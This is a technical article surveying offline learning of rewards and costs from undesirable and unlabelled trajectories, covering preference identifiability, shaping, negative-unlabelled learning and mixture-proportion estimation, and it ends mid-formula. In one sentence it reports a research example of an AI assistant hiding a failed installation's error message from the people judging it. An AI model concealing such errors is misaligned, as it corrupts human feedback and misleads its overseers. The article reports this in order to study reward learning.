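# Learning Rewards and Costs from Undesirable Examples

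## The data, the reward and the cost

Learning from undesirable examples is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a behaviour from recordings of someone performing it. Ordinary imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, but here the labelled recordings show behaviour to avoid. These are usually few and come with a much larger unlabelled set of good and bad recordings. From both sets, the learner estimates how good or harmful each step is, or at least finds a way of acting that avoids the undesirable behaviour. Much of the research uses simulated robots, and a related line of work trains language models on answers that people have marked as bad.

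Learning from undesirable examples is practical because failures tend to leave records. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on this set-up, mentions black-box data from cars that have had accidents and toxic chatbot answers reported by users. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) adds traffic violations in driving data that a company has collected from its customers, and treatments after which patients did badly. In each case somebody already had a reason to pick out the failure, whereas nobody reports an uneventful drive. Labelling a drive as safe also takes more work, because someone has to check all of it, while running one red light is enough to make it unsafe.

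Labelling whole recordings instead of individual moments also saves effort. A person can often tell that a conversation turned toxic, or that a surgical robot's operation went wrong, without being able to quantify the harm at each moment. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives this as the reason for requiring only one label per recording. All these arguments rest on plausible cases. The papers run their experiments on simulated control tasks with a built-in measure of cost, so they do not test how easy real accident records would be to collect or how representative they would be.

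### The decision problem

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. For a car, a state might include its position, its speed and the colour of the next traffic light, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and its answer. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The setting is *offline*, meaning the learner works from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions itself.

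Two numbers attach to each step. The *reward* r(s,a) measures progress on the task when the learner takes action a in state s, and the learner should make it large. The *cost* c(s,a) measures harm, and the learner should keep it within limits. Their sums over a trajectory are its *return* and its *total cost*, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. A *constrained Markov decision process* combines the two with a budget b:

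$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b .$$

With a separate budget, a policy that exceeds b is unacceptable however high its return. If harm were instead subtracted from the reward at a fixed rate, a driver could make up for running a red light by saving enough minutes. In the papers' version of the problem, the learner has only the recordings and whatever marks people have put on them, and does not see r or c.

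### Four kinds of trip

To illustrate the theory, suppose there are four types of car trip, depending on whether it is day or night and whether the driver stops at a red light. Every trip reaches its destination. Running the light is the true fault and has a cost of 1. Darkness has no cost, but a learner that has only the recordings is not given this information.

| Trip | Unlabelled trips (U) | Desirable trips (D) | Undesirable trips (N) |
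|---|---|---|---|
| Day, stops at red | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Night, stops at red | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Day, runs red | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Night, runs red | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |

A *desirable* trajectory achieves the task and respects the constraints, and D is the distribution of such trajectories. An *undesirable* trajectory is one that somebody has marked as behaviour to avoid, with distribution N. The *unlabelled* trajectories mix the two, and their distribution is U. The *undesirable share* κ is the fraction of the unlabelled set that is undesirable, here 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, which gives

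$$U = \kappa N + (1-\kappa) D .$$

For night trips that run the light this reads 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, as in the table. The column for N assumes that the labelled violations are a fair draw from all violations. A police camera that worked only at night would produce a different N from the same traffic. (Notation varies between papers: Jang and colleagues write α for the undesirable share, while in *SafeMIL* α is the desirable share, 1 − κ.)

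Dividing N by U gives the *density ratio*, which is how many times more common a behaviour is among the undesirable examples than among the unlabelled ones. It is 0.50/0.15, about 3.3, for both types of trip that run the light, and zero for both types that stop. The ratio separates the fault from the harmless difference between day and night because, in the table, the labelled trips are half day and half night, as are the violations in the unlabelled set.

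The mixture simplifies the data by sorting every trip into one of two kinds, whereas real drivers also roll a little way over the line or brake late. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) object to the two kinds for this reason in *OSIL* and allow the unlabelled trips any degree of violation.

The budget applies to the average cost over trips, while each label applies to a single trip. With b = 0.10 and discounting ignored, a policy that runs the light on one trip in twenty is within the budget, but an annotator would still mark that trip as undesirable. A policy that reproduced the unlabelled traffic would have an expected total cost of 0.30 and would exceed the budget.

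### From whole trips to single steps

The table counts whole trips. Many methods count single steps instead, with the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, discounted over time:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one, so ρ is a probability distribution, though some authors leave the factor out. With γ = 0.9, a pair that the policy always visits at the first step and never again gets 0.1. If the visit always comes at the second step instead, the pair gets 0.09.

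*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) sets out two facts that make occupancy measures convenient to work with. First, the expected total cost of a policy is the sum of c(s,a) over all state-action pairs, weighted by how often the policy visits them (divided by 1 − γ in the version above). Second, each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. An algorithm can therefore find a good distribution over state-action pairs, then recover the policy by computing the fraction of visits to each state that went to each action. *SafeDICE* and *UNIQ* both work with occupancy measures, and there D, N and U stand for distributions over steps.

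Changing the unit from trips to steps makes N and D overlap almost everywhere, although they do not overlap at all as sets of trips in the example. This is because a trip that runs one red light consists mostly of blameless driving. Ordinary road that appears equally often in good and bad trips has a density ratio of 1, and only the steps around the light stand out. Those few steps have to be judged from a label that covers the whole trip and does not identify them.

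The simplest way to get a policy from recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the recorded action from the recorded state. Ho and Ermon note that it tends to need a lot of data, because small errors lead the learner into states the recordings do not cover, where it makes further errors. Cloning also copies whatever behaviour is in the data, including running red lights if it is applied to the unlabelled trips.

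*Weighted behaviour cloning* gives some recordings more influence than others. It chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)} w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where the sum runs over the recorded steps and w = 1 throughout gives back the plain version. The best choice of w follows from importance sampling, a standard device for making a sample from one distribution stand in for a sample from another. To turn unlabelled trips into a stand-in for desirable ones, weight each by D/U. In the example that is 0.57/0.40 by day and 0.43/0.30 by night, both about 1.43, and zero for every trip that runs the light.

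When some expert recordings are available, a classifier can estimate such a weight by learning to tell them from the pooled recordings. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) studies this kind of cloning. When only undesirable recordings are available, the weight can be estimated with *negative-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier to tell undesirable examples from unlabelled ones. It mirrors the older positive-unlabelled learning, where the few labelled examples are good.

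### What each kind of data asserts

A learner can use four kinds of data, and people commit to much more by supplying some kinds than others.

In a *pairwise comparison*, a person judges which of two trajectories is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers dropped the pairs that contractors could not compare from the data. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the researchers found that people could compare clips more easily than score them in some domains. The judgement is purely relative, so someone who prefers the first of two trips may not find either acceptable, since both may have run a red light.

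To get from such judgements to a reward, most methods assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952 that the later sections use repeatedly. Write R(τ) for the sum of the estimated rewards along trajectory τ. The model sets the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ at

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_1)}{\exp R(\tau_1) + \exp R(\tau_2)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))\big)} .$$

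Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assume that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, and the formula alone gives such mistakes almost no chance. *PrefMoE* (2026) still builds on the formula and counts a tie as half a preference for each option.

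Someone who supplies a *desirable example* claims that the whole trajectory is good enough to copy, in both its results and its conduct, which is a stronger claim than a comparison makes. Methods that infer a reward from expert recordings usually also assume that the expert was nearly optimal. Several older methods combine a few desirable examples with a large unlabelled set. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the richer case where the learner has labelled examples of both expert and undesirable behaviour.

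An *undesirable example* is a trajectory in which something was unacceptable. The label does not specify which step was at fault, how serious the fault was or what the driver should have done instead, and the rest of the trip may have been fine. *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* define their undesirable trajectories as ones that do well on the task but break the constraints, so the typical bad example is a fast, competent drive through a red light. Such examples are harder to learn from than clumsy failures because most of the behavior in them is worth keeping.

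A set of undesirable examples may also be incomplete. Twenty examples of drivers running red lights don't imply that tailgating is acceptable. *DexDICE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports an exploratory comparison in which SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributes this to labelled examples that covered too little of the unsafe behaviour. That explanation comes from a competitor, but the label alone cannot make up for missing examples.

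*Unlabelled examples* don't show whether any single trajectory is desirable. A method can learn from them only by assuming something about the collection as a whole, for instance that it contains a fair amount of desirable behaviour. *UNIQ* allows the collection to include random behaviour too, while *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* assume that even the unlabelled trajectories that violate the constraints perform the task well.

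Desirable and undesirable labels are both *unpaired labels*, meaning that each marks a single trajectory or answer without comparing it to another. One can build pairs from them by treating every unlabelled trip as better than every undesirable one, then apply the Bradley-Terry model as usual, but no annotator made those judgements. In the example, three in ten of these pairs would compare two trips that both ran a red light and rate the unlabelled one as better. Jang and colleagues raised this objection to preference methods in 2023, and the later papers repeat it.

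### A cost function or only a policy

Some methods use this data to learn a reward or cost function, which assigns a number to any state and action, including ones that nobody recorded. Others learn only a policy that avoids the undesirable examples, though both kinds of method may produce equally good driving on familiar roads.

In their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain that a cloned policy remains valid as long as its mapping from states to actions does, while a policy derived from a learned reward remains valid as long as the reward still describes what people want. In their example, the designers of a four-legged robot used expert demonstrations to recover a cost for foot placement as a function of terrain features, and the robot could then plan its steps on other terrain. For cars, a cost on running red lights would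 still apply in a city with a different street plan. An engineer could also read and correct that cost, which is hard to do with a policy.

Ho and Ermon argue the opposite. A cost function explains behaviour but doesn't specify how to act, and finding the best actions under it requires further reinforcement learning, which often takes a lot of computation. They see little reason to learn the cost first if the only goal is good driving, so their method learns the policy directly.

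Methods for undesirable examples fall on both sides of this line, and a paper's use of the word "reward" does not show which side its method is on. SafeDICE computes what the paper calls a preference-based reward, but this is the logarithm of D/U, so it depends on what else is in the unlabelled set. If we apply the same formula to whole trips in the example, a lawful trip scores log(1/0.70), or 0.36. If the share of violators rose to 0.60, the same trip would score 0.92. SafeDICE outputs a policy and uses this number as an intermediate step. UNIQ learns a value function, from which a reward can be derived, and extracts its policy by weighted cloning. SafeMIL and OSIL fit an explicit cost for each step. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) explicitly aims to learn constraints that transfer, though its method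 sees the true rewards and learns from expert behaviour.

Quite different costs can lead to the same driving, so good driving is not enough to show that the correct function has been learned. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward or cost, or would leave several candidates. The *feasible set* contains all the candidates that fit the data equally well. For example, a cost of 1 for running a red light fits the labelled trips in the table, but so does a cost of 1 for every trip, unless other data count against it.

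## Theory: what pairwise comparisons determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the idea of a feasible set precise. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data it would produce. If R* is the true reward, the feasible set is

$$\{R : f(R) = f(R^*)\}.$$

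People seldom need the feasible set to contain only R*, because they usually want the reward for some purpose, such as finding the best policy. If every reward in the set leads to the same best policy, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for that purpose, though it may matter for another, such as staying within a budget.

### Only differences count

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what comparisons leave open. For a set of comparisons in which trajectory τᵢ⁺ beat trajectory τᵢ⁻, the log-likelihood is

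$$\log L(R)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(R(\tau_i^+)-R(\tau_i^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Adding a constant k to every return leaves the likelihood unchanged, because k cancels in each comparison, so more data of this kind cannot determine k. The data do determine the differences between returns. If people choose the first trajectory with probability p, its return minus the second's is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose people prefer trip A to trip B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C 88 per cent. Then A's return is about 1 higher than B's, and B's is about 2 higher than C's, so the model predicts that people would prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

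*ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that, for a fixed set of items, the fitted scores are unique up to one constant if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If annotators compare motorway trips only with motorway trips and city trips only with city trips, each group has its own unknown constant. Similarly, if annotators compare a language model's answers only with other answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant.

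People's choices may also not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The learned scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the researchers chose. If the winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the winners' density to the losers'. This applies to the comparisons between unlabelled and undesirable trajectories that Burnwal and colleagues constructed for a baseline in *OSIL*.

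### Returns without rewards

For whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons determine every return up to one additive constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a short version of the argument, in which each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, and these differences determine the returns up to the common constant. This is enough to find the best policy, because the constant shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. The argument assumes that annotators see everything that happened. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant hides the error message from a failed installation, so the comparisons reflect what people believe about the installation instead of how it went.

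The rewards of single steps remain ambiguous even when the returns are known. The reason is *potential shaping*, which takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero where a trajectory ends) and replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel one after another, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state s₀. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same constant and the comparisons do not change. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole trajectories leave open only these changes and arbitrary changes to steps that no trajectory can reach.

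We can see how shaping affects a cost with the example of a car that approaches a red light and then either runs it or stops. We ignore discounting and set Φ to 1 at the light and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the light | 0 | 1 |
| Run the light | 1 | 0 |
| Stop, then cross on green | 0 | −1 |

Under both versions, a driver who runs the light has a total cost of 1 and a driver who stops has a total cost of 0. But the shaped cost assigns a positive cost to approaching the light and zero cost to running it, so an engineer using it to find the fault would look at the wrong step. Requiring costs to be nonnegative would exclude the shaped cost, but the comparisons do not imply that requirement.

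In principle, shorter fragments remove the ambiguity. If annotators could compare fragments of any length, including a single step with no step at all, noisy comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step. In practice, researchers often show clips of equal length, so adding the same amount to every step raises both clips equally and leaves the comparison unchanged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that such an addition can reverse a task. If the true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives, the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, which fits comparisons of equal-length clips just as well but makes never arriving the best policy. This is consistent with the result for whole trajectories, where the same constant is added to every return, because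 adding an amount to every step raises the return of a 20-step trip twice as much as that of a 10-step trip.

### What the noise contributes

The formula can include an explicit noise level:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))\big),$$

where a high β means that people make few mistakes. Only the product of β and the difference matters, so doubling β and halving all the returns leaves every probability unchanged. Skalse and colleagues take β as given, and this assumption fixes the scale of the returns. For a reward, the scale does not affect the best policy.

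The ambiguity grows if the noise can vary. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each answer its own noise level and show that multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same number does not change the choice probabilities. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each pair its own noise level and its own default tendency towards one option. With that much freedom, any reward function can fit any set of choice probabilities. The precise result for noisy comparisons therefore depends on knowing how people make mistakes.

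If people made no mistakes, their choices would reveal only how they rank the options. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons never determine the scale of the reward, and that in some decision problems they also leave room for distortions of the reward that change the best policy. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, because it then earns 0.5 on average, but worse if the win is worth 9, because it then earns −0.5. In both cases, an annotator who never errs ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last.

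Mistakes thus make comparisons more informative, because their frequency shows how close two options are in value. But this frequency is hard to measure when the options are far apart. With β = 1, the model predicts that people would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Few datasets are large enough to distinguish these rates, and the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allow for would far outnumber the mistakes in either case.

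### Why the constant matters for a cost

The missing constant is harmless for a reward because a policy that maximises expected return also maximises expected return plus k. A constraint, however, compares the expected total cost with a fixed number b, so adding k can turn an acceptable policy into an unacceptable one. Suppose that the budget is 6 and there are three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Total cost | Within budget? | Total cost plus 5 | Within budget? |
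|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | yes | 7 | no |
| B | 5 | yes | 10 | no |
| C | 9 | no | 14 | no |

In both versions B costs 3 more than A, and C costs 4 more than B. If people prefer lower costs and β is 1, they choose A over B 95 per cent of the time and B over C 98 per cent of the time, whichever version is true. But two of the trajectories are within budget in the first version, and none are in the second. Assuming the wrong noise level causes a similar error. With β = 2, the same choices fit costs of 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which would put all three trajectories within budget.

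The budget applies to the average cost, which depends on how large the worst costs are as well as on how the costs are ordered. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that real costs have a long upper tail, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. Costs fitted with the Bradley-Terry model tend to have a more symmetric distribution, so the learned average can be too low and a dangerous policy can appear to meet the budget.

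### Adding a safe or unsafe label

An absolute label ties the costs to the budget. The candidate costs can be written as 2 + k, 5 + k and 9 + k, where k = 0 gives the true costs. If an annotator marks B as safe, then 5 + k ≤ 6, so k is at most 1, which rules out the version with costs of 7, 10 and 14. If an annotator marks C as unsafe, then 9 + k > 6, so k is greater than −3. Together, the two labels determine whether each of the three trajectories is acceptable, but not whether a policy's expected total cost is within budget. For a policy that produces B and C equally often, that cost is 7 + k, which is within budget if k = −2 but not if k = 0.

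Many noisy labels would narrow k further. Li and colleagues treat a safety label as one more comparison, between the trajectory and an imaginary one whose total cost exactly equals the budget:

$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sigma\big(b - C(\tau)\big).$$

Under this model, annotators would mark B as safe 73 per cent of the time and C about 5 per cent of the time, and those frequencies would determine k. An unknown noise level shared by all trajectories would no longer affect the constraint, because it multiplies C − b by a positive number, which cannot change the sign of the average.

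Fang and colleagues prove that labels at two thresholds are sufficient when noise differs between answers. The shares of judgements above each threshold give two equations for an answer's two unknowns, its average reward and its noise level. In their experiments, however, they set the thresholds at quantiles of scores from other reward models or from judges, including language models. These thresholds can fix the scale of a reward, but they do not mark a level of harm that anyone has declared acceptable.

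Comparisons can also outweigh the labels during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example for Safe RLHF, a language-model method whose cost model uses both comparisons and absolute labels. In the example, which has about five answers, an answer labelled safe but slightly worse than another safe answer gets a cost of 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero. The comparisons outweigh the labels because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, while the number of labels grows only linearly.

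Li and colleagues add a margin δ to the training loss to counter underestimated costs. The margin pushes the fitted costs of unsafe trajectories further above the budget. They prove that this makes the upper tail heavier, but not that it matches the real tail, so the choice of δ remains an assumption about how bad the worst cases are.

### Summed reward or regret

The results for summed reward assume that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so summed reward favours the first, but they suspect that most people would prefer the second. They propose that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the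 best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. The regret model uses the same logistic formula and predicts that people are more likely to choose the clip with less regret.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if, given unlimited comparisons between all clips of a fixed length, every best-fitting reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They prove that the regret model is identifiable with or without noise. The summed-reward model can fail to be identifiable when choices are noiseless, when trips vary in length, or when clips contain a single step and so give no information about the discount factor. Identifiability concerns optimal policies, so even for the regret model it guarantees nothing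 about whether a policy stays within a cost budget.

To test the two models on people, the researchers recruited subjects online for a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, -50 for hitting a sheep, and -1 or -2 for an ordinary step, depending on the road. Subjects learned the rules and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing subjects who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

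The average prediction loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the recorded answer a typical probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, but neither model did much better than chance on individual pairs, partly because subjects could answer that two clips were equally good.

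Both models led to near-optimal policies with large training sets, but the regret model did so more often with smaller ones. The researchers collected a second batch of preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without that batch. But they had also taught the subjects the true rewards, and the regret model needs people who can recognise good actions, so it might do less well in an unfamiliar task.

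The two models make the same predictions when annotators compare complete trips from the same starting point and the outcome of every action is certain. The choice between them therefore matters more for short clips than for complete trips.

### Choosing within the feasible set

Most methods deal with the remaining ambiguity by picking one feasible reward and treating it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose preparing for the worst case instead. If 𝓕 is the feasible set and L(r,x) is the loss from decision x when r is the true reward, they choose

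$$x^\dagger\in\arg\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal F} L(r,x).$$

The worst-case loss of that choice also measures how much the ambiguity matters for the decision. If this loss is small, there is little need for more feedback, even when the feasible set contains many different rewards.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return across all feasible rewards and reports the midpoint. Apart from estimation errors, the largest possible error is half the gap between those two values. In one example, six pieces of feedback from an imaginary person, Alice, leave the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL reports 0.2 with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference is 0.39. Using an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error as large as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does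 not establish which policy Alice prefers.

Lazzati and Metelli consider constrained problems only where the cost is already known. If we apply their rule to the three trajectories above, the worst case is the largest possible k. Comparisons alone set no upper limit on k, so a learner that planned for the worst case would have to reject every policy. Marking C as unsafe or requiring costs to be nonnegative would not help, because each excludes only low values of k. Marking B as safe limits k to at most 1. The learner can then plan with costs of 3, 6 and 10, and accept any mixture of A and B. A cautious learner therefore needs confirmation that at least one trajectory is acceptable, which a set of undesirable examples does not provide.

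## Theory: what undesirable and unlabelled examples determine together

An unlabelled set can supply some of this missing evidence, provided that part of it is desirable. A learner can estimate both N and U from recordings. If it also knew κ, it could rearrange the mixture U = κN + (1−κ)D and find the distribution of desirable behaviour by subtraction:

$$D(x)=\frac{U(x)-\kappa N(x)}{1-\kappa}.$$

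*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes the same subtraction in radiation detection. A detector picks up gamma rays from both a source of interest and the background. Laboratory measurements give the spectrum of the source alone, so engineers who know what share of the rays came from the source can subtract the source's contribution, which leaves the background spectrum.

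The mixture also gives the probability that a particular unlabelled trajectory is undesirable. Undesirable trajectories contribute κN(x) to the total density U(x), so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{undesirable}\mid x)=\kappa\,\frac{N(x)}{U(x)} .$$

This probability is the density ratio multiplied by κ. For the four trips, multiplying the ratio of 3.33 for red-light runs by κ = 0.30 gives a probability of 1, and lawful trips get a probability of 0. However, real recordings don't come with a table of densities or a value for κ.

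### Training a classifier without desirable examples

A classifier can take the place of the table. Let g(x) be its output for trajectory x, and let ℓ(g(x), y) be the loss when the correct label is y, with y = +1 for undesirable and y = −1 for desirable. If people had labelled both kinds, training would minimise the expected loss

$$R(g)=\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell(g(x),+1)]+(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(g(x),-1)] .$$

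Only the second term needs desirable examples. Since (1−κ)D = U − κN, the learner can replace that term with two that it can estimate:

$$R(g)=\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell(g(x),+1)]+\mathbb{E}_U[\ell(g(x),-1)]-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell(g(x),-1)] .$$

The middle term treats every unlabelled trajectory as desirable, and the last term corrects for the undesirable ones among them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo et al., 2017) gives the formula for labelled positive examples, which the undesirable examples replace here.

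To see that the correction works, suppose a bad classifier flags every night trip as undesirable. It misses the daytime red-light runs (0.15 of all trips) and wrongly flags the lawful night trips (0.30), so its true error rate is 0.45. The formula adds 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 for the labelled trips it misses to 0.45 for the unlabelled trips it flags, then subtracts 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 as the correction. The result matches the true error rate of 0.45 without using any trips labelled desirable.

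Unlabelled data can even be worth more than a modest number of desirable labels. Kiryo and colleagues explain that, for models of limited flexibility, the error bound is tighter without desirable labels than with n_D of them if

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n_N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-\kappa}{\sqrt{n_D}},$$

where n_N and n_U are the numbers of undesirable and unlabelled examples. With κ = 0.30, 100 undesirable trips and 10,000 unlabelled ones, the left side is 0.04. The condition then holds for any n_D up to about 300.

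Neural networks are usually flexible, and the estimate fails for a network that can memorise its training data. Such a network can learn to flag all the labelled undesirable trips and none of the unlabelled ones. If the loss counts errors, the first two terms are then zero and the correction is −0.30, so the estimated error rate is −0.30. A real error rate can't be negative, and this classifier would accept every red-light run in the unlabelled set. With a loss that has no upper limit, the estimate could fall indefinitely.

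The remedy that Kiryo and colleagues propose is to stop the estimated loss on desirable examples from going below zero:

$$\tilde R(g)=\kappa\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_N[\ell(g(x),+1)]+\max\Big\{0,\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_U[\ell(g(x),-1)]-\kappa\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_N[\ell(g(x),-1)]\Big\} .$$

The hats mark averages over the training samples. During training, if the expression in braces becomes negative on a batch, the algorithm takes a step that raises it. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

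Kiryo and colleagues tested the correction on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. They compared it with the uncorrected method and with an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The uncorrected method had a lower test error than the ordinary classifier early in training but a higher one by the end, while the corrected method finished with the lowest error. The test was favourable because the researchers knew that about half the digits were even and the labelled digits were a fair sample of the even ones. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on both formulas for data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

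### How much of the unlabelled set is undesirable

Both formulas need κ, which the two sets of examples don't determine. The table below shows the distribution of desirable trips that subtraction gives for three values of κ, using the same U and N.

| Trip | D if κ = 0.15 | D if κ = 0.30 | D if κ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, stops at red | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Night, stops at red | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
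| Day, runs red | 0.09 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Night, runs red | 0.09 | 0 | −0.04 |

A share of 0.35 is impossible because it produces negative probabilities. A share of 0.15 is possible if half of the red-light runs in the unlabelled set are desirable trips. A learner that has only the recordings can't rule this out, because they don't show that running a red light is the fault. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) sets out the general argument that if one share fits the data, every smaller share fits too, because D can always include some of the undesirable behaviour.

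The data do determine the largest share that fits, which *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) calls the maximal proportion:

$$\kappa_{\max}=\inf_{x:\,N(x)>0}\frac{U(x)}{N(x)} .$$

This maximum is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30 in the example. The learner can conclude that κ equals the maximum only by making an assumption about desirable behaviour, which it has never seen labelled. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) supplied the standard assumption, which later papers call *irreducibility*. D is irreducible with respect to N if D is not a mixture containing some of N. This requires some undesirable behaviour that is absent from desirable trajectories, or at least vanishingly rare there compared with its frequency in N.

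*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) turns this idea into an algorithm. For each candidate κ, the algorithm does the subtraction and measures the distance from the result to the nearest probability distribution. This distance is zero up to the true share and, under the paper's conditions, starts to grow beyond it, as the negative entries in the table suggest. The algorithm reports the κ at which the growth starts. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the size of the smaller sample, if some function separates part of the undesirable behaviour from the desirable behaviour by a clear margin. The small set of undesirable examples therefore limits the accuracy, however many unlabelled recordings there are.

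Irreducibility can hold even when the two kinds of behaviour overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the curve for the labelled class is at least as wide as the other. Suppose the speeds of good and bad drivers at a junction follow bell curves of equal width, with a higher mean for the bad drivers. Either kind of driver can go at any speed, but the faster the trip, the less likely it is that the driver was good. The estimate then depends on the fastest trips, and there may be very few of them.

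If irreducibility fails, the estimated share is too high. For example, the recordings might omit the colour of the traffic light, and half of the desirable trips might cross the junction without stopping because the light is green. If all undesirable trips also cross without stopping, such trips make up 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65 of the unlabelled set. The estimated undesirable share is then 0.65 instead of 0.30, and every trip through a green light gets a probability of 1 of being undesirable. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example from marketing, where no combination of recorded features makes it certain that a customer will buy.

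They also show how a little outside knowledge can repair the estimate. If the highest probability of being undesirable within some group of trajectories is s, then

$$\kappa=s\cdot\inf_{x\in A}\frac{U(x)}{N(x)},$$

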